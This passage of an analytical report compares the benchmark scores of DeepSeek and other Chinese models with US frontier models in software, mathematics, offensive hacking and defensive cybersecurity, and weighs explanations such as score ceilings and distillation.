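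The software gap seems to have more than doubled between 2025 and 2026 only because the 2026 figures include PortBench. On SWE-Bench Verified, the four models were 8, 7, 7 and 6 points behind. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind GPT-5.5, further behind than V4 Pro was. The 2025 models have only SWE-Bench Verified scores, so they may have been just as weak at rewriting whole programs.

FDD's "near parity" in mathematics overstated how close DeepSeek was at the time. V3.1 was 14 points behind GPT-5 on OTIS-AIME-2025, a larger gap than the 8 points on SWE-Bench Verified. By May 2026, V4 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on the same 30 problems. DeepSeek's models had improved from 78% to 97%. But GPT-5 had already scored 92%, which left OpenAI's next models only 8 points to gain, so the gap had to shrink as DeepSeek approached the maximum score.

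The 2025 results are also evidence against benchmark secrecy as the main explanation for the gap. Both hacking benchmarks in the December table, Cybench and CVE-Bench, are public, and V3.1 was still about 30 points behind on each.

Difficulty does not seem to be the only reason for the gap in hacking. The December table includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It scored lower than V3.1 on all six benchmarks in software, science and mathematics but higher on both hacking benchmarks, with 42% against 37% on CVE-Bench and 49.5% against 40% on Cybench. If the hacking scores reflected only general ability, gpt-oss should have scored lower on those too. V3.1 seems to have had a particular weakness in hacking that not all open-weight models share.

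The weakness persisted in newer Chinese models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* still named cybersecurity as an area where Chinese models fell short.

The Decoder's headline suggests that the cause may be distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many people believe that Chinese companies have relied on it, though Tom's Hardware notes that several deny this. American developers try to block dangerous hacking requests, so a company that copied their models would probably collect fewer good examples of hacking than of mathematics. This is only a guess about V4 Pro, and it would not explain the gaps in rewriting programs or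 solving picture puzzles, which no developer has reason to block.

The weakness may also be limited to offensive work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on defensive work, including writing database queries and rules that detect suspicious activity. The best open-weight and best closed models were never more than 0.04 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A model listed as DeepSeek V4 Pro, possibly a later version than the one CAISI tested, tied for first place on one stage with a perfect score. The typical closed model still scored higher than the typical open-weight one on most measures, though on two of them open-weight models had led under the benchmark's original scoring rules.
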